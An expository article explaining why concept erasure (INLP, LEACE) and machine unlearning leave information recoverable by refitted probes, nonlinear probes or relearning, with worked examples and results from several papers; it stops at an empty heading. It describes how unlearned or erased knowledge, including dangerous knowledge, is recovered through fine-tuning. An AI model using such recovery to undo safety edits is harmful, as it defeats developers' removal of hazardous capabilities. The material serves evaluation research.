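# Redundant encoding and why concept erasure and unlearning leave recoverable information

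## What erasure and unlearning try to remove, and what redundant encoding means

Concept erasure and machine unlearning are two families of methods for removing information from a trained neural network. Concept erasure edits the numbers a network computes while processing an input, so that nobody can predict some attribute, such as a person's gender, from them. Unlearning edits the network's weights, the parameters set by training, so that the network behaves as if it had never learned certain data or facts. Researchers use erasure mostly for fairness and to find out what information a network relies on. They use unlearning to protect privacy, address copyright concerns and remove dangerous knowledge. Both kinds of method often pass one test but fail another, because someone can recover the information by training a new classifier or fine-tuning the network a little. The usual explanation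 is that the network held multiple copies of the information, which is called redundant encoding, and the method removed only some of them.

### Representations, probes and weights

A neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list that a layer computes for an input is the input's representation at that layer. This list is a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space corresponds to a weighted sum of the numbers.

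*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) uses 393,423 short biographies from the web, each labeled with a gender and one of 28 professions. BERT, a language model from Google, turns each biography into a single vector. A company might want to predict professions from these vectors without the predictions depending on gender.

To test whether the representations encode gender, researchers train a probe, a separate classifier that predicts the concept from the representations without changing the network. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the coordinates and compares it with a threshold, so for a two-valued concept it uses a single direction. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can also use squares and products of coordinates. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) reports that a linear probe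 predicts gender from BERT's biography vectors with 99.1% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender. Concept erasure is an attempt to lower the probe's accuracy to that baseline.

The simplest eraser projects out the probe's direction. If ŵ is a vector of length one along that direction, the edit replaces each representation h with h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ, which sets the probe's weighted sum to zero for every input. Most methods build on this step. INLP repeats it with a freshly trained probe each time, and LEACE computes a single linear edit in closed form. These methods aim for linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of the concept achieves a lower convex loss than a constant guess. (A loss is a penalty for wrong predictions, and the usual ones for training linear classifiers are convex.) Ravfogel and colleagues' earlier definition used accuracy instead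 of loss, and the two definitions can disagree, as an example below shows.

Suppose a developer wants a language model to unlearn forty facts about a novelist, such as her birthplace, the titles of her books, and the name of her first publisher. Unlearning has to change the model's weights, because the model computes its answers from them and no single vector contains the facts. The developer assembles a forget set (text about the novelist) and a retain set (text on which performance should stay the same), then trains the model further until it fails a quiz on the forget set but still does well on the retain set.

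### A second test

Naowarat and colleagues took the gender direction that a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, had found in the biography vectors. A probe given only that direction reached 99.3% accuracy. After they removed the direction, a new linear probe trained on what was left reached 98.7%.

Repeating the projection helps, but only against linear probes. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on word embeddings, which are vectors for single words, and a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85.0% on the same vectors. A different nonlinear classifier (a support vector machine with a radial kernel) did no better than chance, so a probe's failure may reflect the limits of the probe more than a lack of information in the vectors. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure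 and Steering* (2026) addresses this by testing its erased biography vectors with three further families of nonlinear probe, which score between 0.6 and 3.1 points above always guessing the most common class.

Unlearning can also leave information recoverable. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), an image classifier that had unlearned one of its ten categories labelled 0.00% of that category's images correctly, yet a linear probe on its representations recovered the category 74.68% of the time. That figure should be compared with probe accuracy on a network that has never seen the category, because such a network still computes general visual features from which a probe trained on the original labels can learn the category. The same paper describes a probe accuracy of 46.0%, for a different unlearning method, as close to that of a network retrained without the category. Only the excess over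 roughly 46%, which is still large, therefore suggests that unlearning was incomplete.

With language models, the second test is often relearning, in which testers fine-tune the model on ten of the forty facts and then ask about the other thirty. If the model's answers are correct again, those thirty facts cannot have come from the fine-tuning data.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

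Redundant encoding means that the same information about a concept is available from two or more parts or forms of a network, each usable without the others. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the smallest example. Let y be a binary concept and let the representation contain it twice, h = (y, y). Suppose a probe uses the first coordinate. Projecting that coordinate out leaves h′ = (0, y). The old probe now gives the same output for every input, but a new probe can read y from the second coordinate with no loss.

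Whether projecting out one direction removes both copies depends on the probe's weights. If the probe weights both coordinates equally, it lies along (1, 1), and projecting out that direction gives (0, 0), which deletes both copies. With weights of 2 and 1, the projection leaves (−y/5, 2y/5), and a new probe can still recover y exactly. So y remains recoverable after a one-direction edit unless the probe weights the two copies in the same proportion as they appear in the representation.

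Partial information decomposition, a branch of information theory, distinguishes redundant encoding from other ways that sources can carry information. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) splits what two sources jointly reveal about a target into three parts: unique information, which only one source carries; redundant information, which both carry; and synergistic information, which is available only from the two together. Let y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. For an example of synergy, let a be an independent fair coin flip, also +1 or −1, and let b = a·y. Then y = a·b, so a and b together reveal the full one bit of information in y, but each alone is independent of y.

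| Representation | Bits about y in the first coordinate | In the second | In both together | Left after deleting the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique: (y, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Redundant: (y, y) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Synergistic: (a, b), with ab = y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Writing I for mutual information (the number of bits that one thing reveals about another), U₁ and U₂ for the unique parts, R for redundancy and S for synergy, the bookkeeping is

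I(y; h₁) = U₁ + R, I(y; h₂) = U₂ + R, I(y; h₁, h₂) = U₁ + U₂ + R + S.

These are three equations with four unknowns. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives R − S, which is zero both for a representation with one bit each of redundancy and synergy and for a representation with neither. In the table, requiring every part to be nonnegative is enough to determine all the values, but in general we also need a definition of redundancy, and researchers disagree about which one to use. Williams and Beer take the least information that any source provides about each outcome and average it over outcomes. Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, object that this treats sources that provide the same amount of information as if they provided the same information. If one coordinate holds one bit of a two-bit target and another coordinate holds the other bit,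 the formula gives one bit of redundancy even though the coordinates have nothing in common. They also note that there was no consensus on how to measure synergy.

The synergistic row explains how a concept can escape a linear probe. Whatever y is, a and b each average zero, so any weighted sum of them averages zero as well. Since a convex function's average is never below its value at the average, no linear predictor can then have a lower convex loss than a constant, and the representation is linearly guarded although it determines y completely. (Accuracy is less strict here. A linear rule that answers +1 only when a and b are both +1 is right three times in four.)

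Information that a nonlinear probe recovers is not always a second copy. In the synergistic row, the only copy of y is spread across two coordinates, and deleting either one destroys it. The encoding is redundant when y can also be read directly from a single coordinate, as in h = (y, a, b) with ab = y. Griffith and Koch use this arrangement as an example, and *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2022), which applies the decomposition to neural networks, also describes how the same information can be available from one source alone or from two others combined. Deleting the first coordinate achieves linear guardedness, because no linear predictor of y then has a lower convex loss than a constant guess, but y can still be recovered by multiplying a and b.

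### Where copies may lie

Which copies an edit misses depends on where it acts, and there are four places to look.

1. Other directions of the same layer. This is the h = (y, y) case, and in the biography vectors it is the natural reading of the 98.7% that survived the removal of a direction.
2. Higher-order statistics of the same layer. The average representation may be identical for men and women while the spread of the coordinates, or the way they vary together, still differs. Linear probes cannot use such differences to lower their loss; nonlinear ones can.
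3. Other layers and components. An edit at one layer does not reach back to earlier layers, and in many architectures later components can draw on earlier results by a route that goes around the edited part.
4. The weights. A language model might store the novelist's birthplace in the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) inside its layers and also in its token embeddings, the vectors from which it starts for each word or piece of a word. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) traces part of the knowledge that returns on relearning to methods that edit the MLPs and leave the embeddings as they were.

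*Inference Dynamics* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, gives a similar list of what can still influence a decision after linear erasure: effects in nonlinear form, spread over other units, or already absorbed by later computation. The last is more a result of using the concept than another copy of it. If the network has already used gender to shift its prediction towards "nurse", deleting gender afterwards does not undo that shift.

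### Suppression and entanglement

Information can also come back without a second copy. Suppression stops knowledge from reaching the output but leaves its stored form largely intact. Entanglement means that the target concept shares directions or weights with other concepts, so removing one damages the others.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, demonstrated both suppression and removal in a small network. It compresses sixteen features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. Two of the features, A and B, lie in opposite directions on one axis. They froze the compressing half and trained the rest to stop reconstructing B. They measured detection as the probability that an input with B gets a higher output than an input without it, so 0.5 is chance. After the training, detection was 0.505. Restoring one number, the bias (a constant offset) on B's output,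 raised it to 0.815. B had a single direction throughout, and its signal was still present but below the threshold at which the output switches on. Removing B's direction instead also brought detection to chance, at 0.499, but more than doubled the error on A, from 0.0203 to 0.0457. Freezing the compressing half guaranteed that B's stored form would survive, so the experiment illustrates suppression but does not show how common it is.

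Under all three explanations, a probe can succeed after a quiz has failed. But the explanations predict different results when someone removes or restores one site.

If the encoding is redundant, deleting one copy should leave the concept recoverable from the rest. It should become unrecoverable only when every copy is deleted, and restoring any one copy should make it recoverable again. The network's performance is not a reliable test of whether the concept is still encoded because, as Jiang points out, the later layers may use only one of the copies. Deleting that copy ruins performance even though a new probe can still recover the concept, while deleting an unused copy doesn't affect performance.

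Suppression implies that the knowledge is stored in one form and blocked from reaching the output. Deleting that form should then prevent recovery by any probe, or by any fine-tuning that doesn't teach the material again. Removing the block should restore all of the knowledge, including facts that weren't retrained. Recovery also has to be selective, raising B's output more on inputs that contain B than on inputs that don't. When Samanta and colleagues replaced B's hidden score with its absolute value, B's output rose, but it rose more on inputs without B, and the detection score fell to 0.159.

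When A and B are entangled, deleting B while preserving A requires more distortion the more their directions overlap. If the directions have cosine ρ (0 at right angles, 1 or −1 on the same axis), Samanta and colleagues prove that any linear edit which deletes B's direction and preserves A's exactly must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). That is about 2.3 at ρ = 0.9, and at ρ = ±1 no such edit exists. A method that has to preserve A will therefore tend to leave some of B behind. Training that restores A should also restore B, even when the training data contain no B. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) proposes this as one reason why fine-tuning on unrelated material can reverse an erasure. Its other hypothesis is that the erasure was shallow, leaving the weights so close to their old values that small changes undo it.

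The biographies also show some entanglement, but it is stronger in one direction. When Naowarat and colleagues erased gender with LEACE, a profession probe's error rose only from 25.3% to 26.5%. Erasing profession raised a gender probe's error from 0.9% to 15.1%. Profession has 28 values and takes up many more directions than gender, which gives it more room to overlap. The proportion of women also varies by profession, so some of the added error may come from the biographies themselves and not from how BERT represents them.

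## One concept readable along several directions

The simplest place for a second copy of a concept is another direction in the same layer. Researchers can look for one by deleting the direction that a probe uses and training a new probe on what remains. INLP, introduced by Ravfogel and colleagues, repeats this until new probes fail, which often takes dozens of rounds. Removing a single better-chosen direction can often have the same effect, so the number of rounds is not a count of the copies.

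### Removing one direction at a time

INLP starts from a set of representations labeled for the concept. For a concept with two values it works as follows.

1. Train a linear classifier on the representations and scale its weight vector to length one. Call this vector w₁.
2. Project w₁ out of every representation, replacing h with h − (h·w₁)w₁.
3. Train a new classifier on the result. If it beats always guessing the more common value, project out its direction w₂ too, and continue.

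Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, because the edited representations no longer vary along those. The edit after n rounds is therefore a single projection,

P = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − w₂w₂ᵀ − … − wₙwₙᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and wwᵀ extracts a vector's component along w. It costs n dimensions. If the concept has more than two values, the classifier has one weight vector per value, and each round removes every direction those vectors span.

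Ravfogel and colleagues give a geometric reason for repeating the projection. In a high-dimensional space, several directions can each capture part of the relation between the representations and the concept, so a new classifier often succeeds after the first projection. They also found these directions hard to guess. Ten rounds of INLP on word embeddings lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on gender to 54.4%, but removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the differences between "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", left it at 80.7%. For BERT's biography vectors they ran 300 rounds. They describe the gender subspace as spanned by "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions".

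### What a refitted probe finds

Jiang ran the same kind of test inside small networks trained on three tasks. In each task, the relevant concept is the answer the network has to output, so it is known exactly. In the parity task, the network reads zeros and ones and outputs after each digit whether the number of ones so far is odd. In the permutation task (S₃), it reads a sequence of swaps and rotations of three objects and outputs which of the six possible orders they are in. In the bracket task (Dyck-2), it outputs how many brackets are open, from 0 to 10. Jiang trained five architectures on each task: a transformer, two older recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU), and two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2), which also carry a running state along the sequence. Each network had four layers and 128 numbers per representation. Jiang used four random seeds for each combination of task and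 architecture, for a total of 60 runs.

After Jiang deleted one probe direction, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original probe's accuracy in 58 of the 60 runs. The two exceptions were both Mamba networks trained on parity, and only one of them lost much accuracy. When the answer had more than two possible values, deleting the whole space spanned by the probe's weight vectors didn't prevent recovery either.

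The deletion affected the networks' own answers much less uniformly. Their accuracy fell by close to a third on the bracket task, but by at most 4.9% on the other two. The information was still in the layer on all three tasks, so these drops don't show whether the networks need it.

Jiang then ran INLP at the first layer where the answer was readable, with a limit of 100 directions, and deleted the same directions inside the running network. Deleting many directions can damage the network whatever they encode, so Jiang also deleted the same number of random directions as a control. The table gives averages over four seeds for five of the fifteen combinations. Task loss is the fraction of the network's above-chance accuracy lost after deletion.

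| Task and network | Directions removed | Probe accuracy left (chance) | Task loss | Task loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 (0.500) | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.859 (0.500) | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Permutations, Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.184 (0.167) | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| Permutations, LSTM | 100 | 0.561 (0.167) | 0.925 | 0.000 |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 0.314 (0.091) | 0.932 | 0.586 |

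The average number of directions removed ranged from 66 to 100, and in twelve of the fifteen combinations some runs hit the limit before the probe fell to chance. The losses on parity and permutations are clearly specific to the directions INLP chose. For brackets, removing 100 random directions does so much damage that a smaller deletion gives a fairer comparison. The transformer lost 0.829 of its above-chance accuracy when 32 INLP directions were removed, compared with 0.038 for 32 random directions.

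Removing more directions doesn't guarantee that the information is gone, even when it greatly reduces task accuracy. The parity LSTM lost nearly all of its task accuracy, but a new probe could still read parity 86% of the time.

The opposite happened in one Mamba run on parity. After INLP removed 23 directions, a new probe reached only 51.4% accuracy, but the network performed as well as before. The deletion was at the last of the four layers, so the network had almost no computation left to work out the answer again. The output stage may have used a nonlinear trace of parity. Alternatively, a linear rule may still have been accurate even though probe training didn't find it, since an accurate rule need not have a low convex loss. Jiang doesn't establish which explanation is right, and this is only one run. Still, it shows that a probe at chance doesn't guarantee that the network has lost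 access to the concept.

Concepts were harder to erase from larger networks. Jiang fine-tuned two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on parity and brackets and let INLP remove up to 256 of their 768 dimensions. Only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance. On parity, the partial erasure still reduced above-chance accuracy by 71% for Pythia and 89% for Mamba, while erasing random directions reduced it by 2.4% and 1.3%. Jiang interprets this as 768 dimensions holding the answer "far more redundantly" than 128 do. That would follow if each round of INLP removed one copy of the answer.

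### How many directions have to go

A theorem by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, gives the number of directions that actually have to be removed. Let X be the representation and Z the concept. The representation is linearly guarded if and only if

E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every value i,

that is, if the average representation is the same for every value of the concept.

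Equal averages are enough, by the argument given earlier for the pair (a, b) with ab = y. They are also necessary. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the slope of the loss in the probe's weights at the best constant guess is proportional to the difference between a class's average and the overall average. If these differ, the slope isn't zero, and a small change to the weights in the right direction lowers the loss.

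A linear edit x → Px + b therefore achieves linear guardedness exactly when PΣ_XZ = 0, where Σ_XZ is the matrix of covariances between the coordinates of X and indicators for the values of Z. For a two-valued concept, every column of this matrix points along the difference between the two class averages, so projecting out that one direction is always enough, no matter how many directions a probe could have used. Erasing a concept with k values requires removing at most k − 1 directions. That means one direction for parity, at most five for the six permutations, and at most ten for the eleven bracket depths, whereas INLP removed between 66 and 100.

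The gap arises because a good probe usually doesn't point along the difference in averages. Suppose y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a representation has two coordinates with independent normal noise:

x₁ = y + noise with standard deviation 0.1,
x₂ = y + noise with standard deviation 1.

The two coordinates encode y redundantly, so y can be predicted from either one alone. The first is a clean copy that gives the right answer almost every time, and the second is a noisy copy that gives it about 84% of the time.

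The difference between the class averages points along (1, 1), because y shifts both coordinates equally. But the best linear probe weights each coordinate by its shift divided by its noise variance, which gives 1/0.01 = 100 for the first and 1/1 = 1 for the second. Its direction is (100, 1), so it hardly uses the noisy copy. Projecting out (100, 1) leaves only the perpendicular direction (−1, 100), along which the coordinate is

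(100x₂ − x₁)/√10,001 ≈ 0.99y + noise with standard deviation 1.00.

A new probe predicts y from this with about 84% accuracy. If we project out (1, 1) instead, a single projection removes both copies of y, because only x₁ − x₂ remains and the two y's cancel. The remainder is noise, so any probe, linear or not, has 50% accuracy.

The same mismatch appears in Jiang's networks. When a probe is trained on rescaled coordinates and then converted back to the original scale, it gives extra weight to coordinates that barely vary. In pretrained Mamba on the parity task, the representations varied no more along the probe's direction, on average, than along a random one. Deleting that direction changed the representations very little, so we shouldn't expect the deletion to have removed the concept.

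### Reading in one direction, subtracting in another

LEACE chooses the smallest edit that satisfies the theorem. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X]).

Here W whitens the data, rescaling it to have equal variance in every direction; P is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ_XZ; and W⁺ undoes the whitening. LEACE therefore centers and whitens x, finds the part correlated with the concept, converts that part back to the original coordinates and subtracts it. This edit has the smallest mean squared change of all linear edits that achieve linear guardedness.

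For a two-valued concept, write δ for the difference between the class averages and Σ for the covariance matrix of X. If Σ is invertible, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − E[X])] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

The fraction is the output of a least-squares probe, up to scale. So LEACE reads the concept along the probe's direction but subtracts along the difference in averages, while INLP uses the probe's direction for both. In the example, LEACE computes its best estimate of y, (100x₁ + x₂)/101, and subtracts it from both coordinates.

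| Edit to (x₁, x₂) | Accuracy of a new linear probe | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 100% | 0 |
| Project out the probe's direction (100, 1) | about 84% | 1.03 |
| Project out the remaining direction as well | 50% | 3.01 |
| Project out the mean difference (1, 1) | 50% | 2.51 |
| LEACE | 50% | 2.02 |

INLP needs two rounds here, which remove the entire representation because it has only two dimensions. The mean projection and LEACE both preserve x₁ − x₂, which contains no information about y but might be useful for other tasks.

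### One projection in practice

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, tested the single mean projection on the word embeddings and gender labels that Ravfogel and colleagues had used. It reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP took 14 rounds to reduce it to 50.51%.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues trace the difference to the classifier that INLP used, a support vector machine. This classifier looks for the widest gap between two groups of points, so its direction depends on the points at the edges of the groups, and most interior points have no effect. Two datasets whose groups have the same edges but very different interiors therefore give the same direction, yet projecting it out may mix the groups well in one dataset and leave them largely separate in the other. An average depends on every point, but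 a few extreme points can pull it away from the rest. They describe a variant based on a multidimensional median that resists this but takes a lot of computation.

INLP's extra rounds also made the similarities between word vectors agree better with human judgments, but this improvement seems to have come from having fewer dimensions and had little to do with gender. After 35 rounds, the correlation on a standard word-similarity test rose from 0.373 to 0.489, while the single mean projection raised it only to 0.385. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed the mean projection with 34 projections along random directions, the correlation rose to 0.478 on average, with a 95% range of 0.46 to 0.50 that includes INLP's result. Most of INLP's gain also came after the classifier was already near chance.

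The way researchers labeled these words makes it even harder to interpret the INLP count as a number of copies. They labeled a word male-biased or female-biased by its projection onto the difference between "he" and "she", so this direction determines the label by definition. Other directions predict the label because they correlate with it across the vocabulary. A new probe can use those correlations after the "he" minus "she" direction is removed, but they don't mean that the embeddings store gender in 14 separate places.

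Extra directions can also distort conclusions about what a network uses. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information, with 18 categories such as noun and verb, from one layer of BERT at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions, and a classifier still did better than guessing the most common category, while LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. Deletion harmed BERT's word predictions most at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. If the smaller edit is the better guide, a researcher using INLP would have located BERT's reliance on parts of speech in the wrong layer. The same problem affects Jiang's task losses. The random controls show that INLP's directions matter to the networks, but most of those directions did not need to be removed to guard the concept, and they may have carried other information as well.

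### The count depends on the coordinates

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, prove that the number of rounds can change even when the information does not. Let S and N be independent normal variables, let the concept be the sign of S, and let the representation be

X = (S + aN, N).

For any fixed a, we can recover S and N from X and then compute X for any other value of a. All these representations therefore contain the same information and allow the same linear predictions. But repeated projection takes one round when a = 0 and two rounds for every other value.

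The case a = 1 shows why. A probe recovers S exactly by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). Projecting that out of (S + N, N) gives

(N + S/2, N + S/2).

A new probe can now guess the sign of S with about 65% accuracy, so a second round follows. But the second coordinate held no second copy of S before the edit. It was N, which alone carries no information about S, and the projection moved half of S into it. Projecting out the difference in averages, which is (1, 0) for every a, would have erased S in one step.

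The proof covers least-squares probes, with or without the usual penalty on large weights. It assumes unlimited data and a procedure that stops only when the probe's weights are exactly zero. Practical versions stop at a threshold, so they miss the mixing when a is small enough. Jin and colleagues tested how much this matters by training probes to predict an angle from four-dimensional representations, two dimensions of which held the angle before mixing. Each round removed two directions. With 4,000 examples, all 20 unmixed runs and every run with a = 0.25 stopped after one round, while every run with a at 0.5 or above continued. At a = 1 the average was 5.75 rounds, with the count capped at eight. At two directions per round, that is more than eleven directions in a four-dimensional space, so not every round can have removed new ones.

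They saw the same dependence in V-JEPA2, a video model, when they erased the concept of whether a hand in an image is touching an object. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). AUROC was 0.822 before erasure. After ten removals, it fell to 0.665 in the model's own coordinates, but only to 0.776 when they first stretched the space so that some directions grew up to ten times as much as others. AUROC was higher in the stretched space in all 25 comparisons. Rotating the space without stretching it made no difference.

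The dependence on coordinates disappears if the procedure measures angles with the data's covariance, because the covariance changes along with the coordinates. LEACE does this in its whitening step. Using the covariance is still a choice, as Jin and colleagues stress, and we cannot tell from it how many meaningful parts a concept has.

The number of rounds can be smaller or larger than the number of copies, so it neither equals nor bounds that number. The representation (y, y) contains two copies, but a probe that weights them equally removes both in one round. The two-noise example also contains two copies, and it takes two rounds. The mixed representation (S + N, N) takes two rounds even though one of its coordinates carries no information about the concept.

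Jiang's refitted probes show that the concept remains linearly readable after someone deletes a probe's direction. Redundancy among directions is a good explanation for this, since the probe relies on the cleanest signal and deleting its direction leaves the others intact. Redundancy cannot explain recovery after LEACE on the data used to fit it, because LEACE makes the class averages exactly equal there, which removes every linear copy of the concept in the layer. If a new probe trained on those representations still recovers the concept, it must use something other than the averages, such as differences in variance.

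### New data and subgroups

The guarantee concerns averages, which can change between datasets. Suppose that in new data for the two-noise example, the second coordinate shifts twice as far, so that x₂ = 2y + noise. An eraser fitted to the old data still projects out (1, 1), leaving x₁ − x₂, which now equals −y plus noise. A new linear probe can predict y from this with about 84% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues state that INLP assumes the training data is large enough and comes from the same distribution as the test data. Haghighatkhah and colleagues add that unrepresentative labeled examples would harm all of these projection methods.

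An eraser can fail on new examples even when the distribution hasn't changed, because its estimates of the averages are poor. Jin and colleagues measured this in a case where the correct answer is a single direction. Each example had 1,024 independent normal coordinates, and the concept was the sign of the first. They fitted a mean projection on one sample, trained a new probe on a second, and tested the probe on a third.

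| Examples used to fit the mean projection | AUROC of a new probe |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.881 |
| 1,000 | 0.754 |
| 2,000 | 0.683 |
| 4,000 | 0.622 |
| 8,000 | 0.572 |
| True direction known | 0.499 |

With 100 examples, the sampling errors in the other 1,023 coordinates add up to several times the length of the true difference, so the estimated direction is mostly noise and the projection removes the wrong direction. Someone who didn't know how the data were made could easily mistake the 0.881 for evidence of a second copy. A version of LEACE with a stabilized covariance estimate behaved similarly on V-JEPA2's features. For touch in still images, AUROC fell from 0.876 with 100 fitting examples to 0.647 with 6,000. Those features have no known correct answer, so sampling error may not explain all of the remaining signal. Jin and colleagues also point out that a probe trained on the same examples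 used to fit the eraser must, by algebra, score exactly 0.500, so it can't test whether the erasure will carry over to new examples.

Subgroups raise another problem, which more data doesn't solve. Male and female biographies can have the same average overall even if male nurses differ from female nurses, as long as differences in other professions cancel this out. Ravfogel and colleagues recognized that gender might then be recoverable from the nurses' biographies alone, so they trained each round's classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession.

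Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's biography vectors across the whole dataset, then measured how much more often a profession classifier recognized each profession correctly for one gender than for the other. Erasure reduced this gap, combined over all professions, from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier on the erased vectors brought it back up to 0.158. Differences between men and women within professions would produce this result. They are not the only possible cause, because the classifier picks the highest of 28 scores, and two groups with the same average scores can still differ in how often a particular score is highest.

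## Information left in variances and higher-order statistics

LEACE makes the class averages equal, but the classes can still differ in their variances or in how their coordinates correlate. A nonlinear probe can often use these differences to predict the concept accurately.

### Equal means, unequal variances

Suppose a representation has one coordinate, x, and a concept has two equally common values, narrow and wide. In the narrow class, x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In the wide class, x is also normal with mean 0, but its variance is 9.

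LEACE changes nothing here. The covariance between x and the concept is zero, so the projection in LEACE's formula is zero too, and r(x) = x. Yet points far from zero come mostly from the wide class. The most accurate rule picks the wide class wherever its density is higher, that is, where

(1/3)·exp(−x²/18) > exp(−x²/2).

Taking logarithms gives x² > (9/4)·ln 3, or |x| > 1.57. This rule is right for 88% of the narrow class and 60% of the wide class, or 74% overall.

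Even a plain threshold does better than chance. A rule that labels a point "wide" whenever x > 1.57 is right for 94% of the narrow class and 30% of the wide class, or 62% overall. This doesn't contradict linear guardedness, which concerns convex losses, not accuracy. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but a convex loss grows with the size of the mistake, and the wide class has many points around −4 or −5, where such a rule's output is far on the wrong side.

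A probe that also receives x² can easily distinguish the two classes, because x² averages 1 in the narrow class and 9 in the wide class. More generally, if two classes have equal means but different variances or covariances, the average squares or products of their coordinates also differ. A small neural network can learn to approximate these squares and products.

If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, LEACE stops any probe from doing better than guessing, because equal means make the two distributions identical. LEACE also applies the same linear map to every example, so it can't create a difference in covariance between classes that had none. If the network is frozen, any such difference that a probe finds after LEACE was already there.

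### When the remainder is a second copy

Now suppose the representation has two coordinates and the concept y is +1 or −1. The first coordinate is y plus normal noise of variance 1, and a threshold on it recovers y 84% of the time. The second is the x of the previous example, with variance 9 when y = +1 and variance 1 when y = −1. LEACE sets the first coordinate to a constant and leaves the second unchanged, so a nonlinear probe still recovers y 74% of the time. If we delete the second coordinate instead, a linear probe recovers y 84% of the time. The encoding is redundant because either coordinate can be used to predict y without the other, the first through its mean and the second through its variance.

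The one-coordinate example has no such redundancy because the means never encoded the concept. The same is true of the synergistic pair (a, b) with ab = y, where only the covariance between a and b depends on y. A nonlinear probe that succeeds on either representation is using the only encoding of the concept.

We need to know how well a linear probe did before the erasure to tell these cases apart. If it did well, and a nonlinear probe does well afterwards on the same frozen network, then the means and the higher-order statistics both carried the concept. They must also have carried it for largely the same examples. If the linear probe is right on 99% of examples and the nonlinear probe on 85%, both are right on at least 84%.

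### What probes recover after linear erasure

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found that word embeddings still grouped into male-biased and female-biased words after other researchers had removed a gender direction from them. This doesn't show that the remaining information was nonlinear, because removing one direction can leave linear copies behind. Ravfogel and colleagues provide better evidence of nonlinear information in word embeddings. After INLP had brought a linear classifier down to chance, a small neural network could still predict gender.

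Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) ran the broadest recent test in *MANCE*. They erased three concepts from the middle-layer representations of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, giving 39 combinations of model and concept. The concepts were the gender of the person in a biography, whether a response is safe, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. After each erasure, they trained a new two-layer neural network with 128 hidden units to predict the concept and tested it on held-out examples.

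After LEACE, the new network was still 18.6 percentage points more accurate, on average, than always guessing the more common class. Its accuracy fell to chance, defined as within half a percentage point of that baseline, in only 5 of the 39 combinations. Results varied widely between concepts. Linear methods already removed sycophancy, while gender was the hardest to remove.

Avitan and colleagues also tried to reduce the covariance differences with a simple step called CovMatch. It subtracts one class's covariance matrix from the other's, finds the two directions in which the classes' variances differ most, and projects them out. Adding it after LEACE lowered the average from 18.6 points to 8.9, so about half of what the network recovered depended on those two directions. That half may include higher-order differences as well as covariance differences, because a projection deletes everything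 along a direction. The remaining 8.9 points could come from smaller covariance differences in other directions or from statistics beyond the covariance.

The remainder was smaller for images, where LEACE and INLP left 4 to 7 points for 40 facial attributes in the vision model CLIP's representations of celebrity photographs. The probes may have been weaker here, since Avitan and colleagues used 1,200 training images per attribute, compared with 7,200 training texts per concept.

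In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire looked at where information remains after erasure. They fine-tuned the vision model DINOv2 to tell landbirds from waterbirds on 2,066 images in which every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water. The model could use either the bird or the background to predict the label, so the researchers tried to erase background information at the model's ninth block while training continued.

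After LEACE, the original linear probe for the background had an AUROC of 0.44 at that block, and a refitted linear probe reached 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. The two backgrounds had the same average representation, but their points spread out in different directions, so a nonlinear probe could still distinguish them by their covariances. A nonlinear probe could also read the background after INLP or a simple projection. The linear probes worked again within two more layers, because later layers can multiply features together and turn a difference in covariance back into a difference in means.

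The model was still training, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the covariance difference existed before LEACE. When Fel and colleagues erased the background at the last layer, both the linear and nonlinear probes failed. They attribute this to the classifier above that layer, which they say was linear and couldn't use a nonlinear encoding. This explanation is doubtful because the classifier they describe for a trainable DINOv2 has three layers with nonlinear units.

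### The product code

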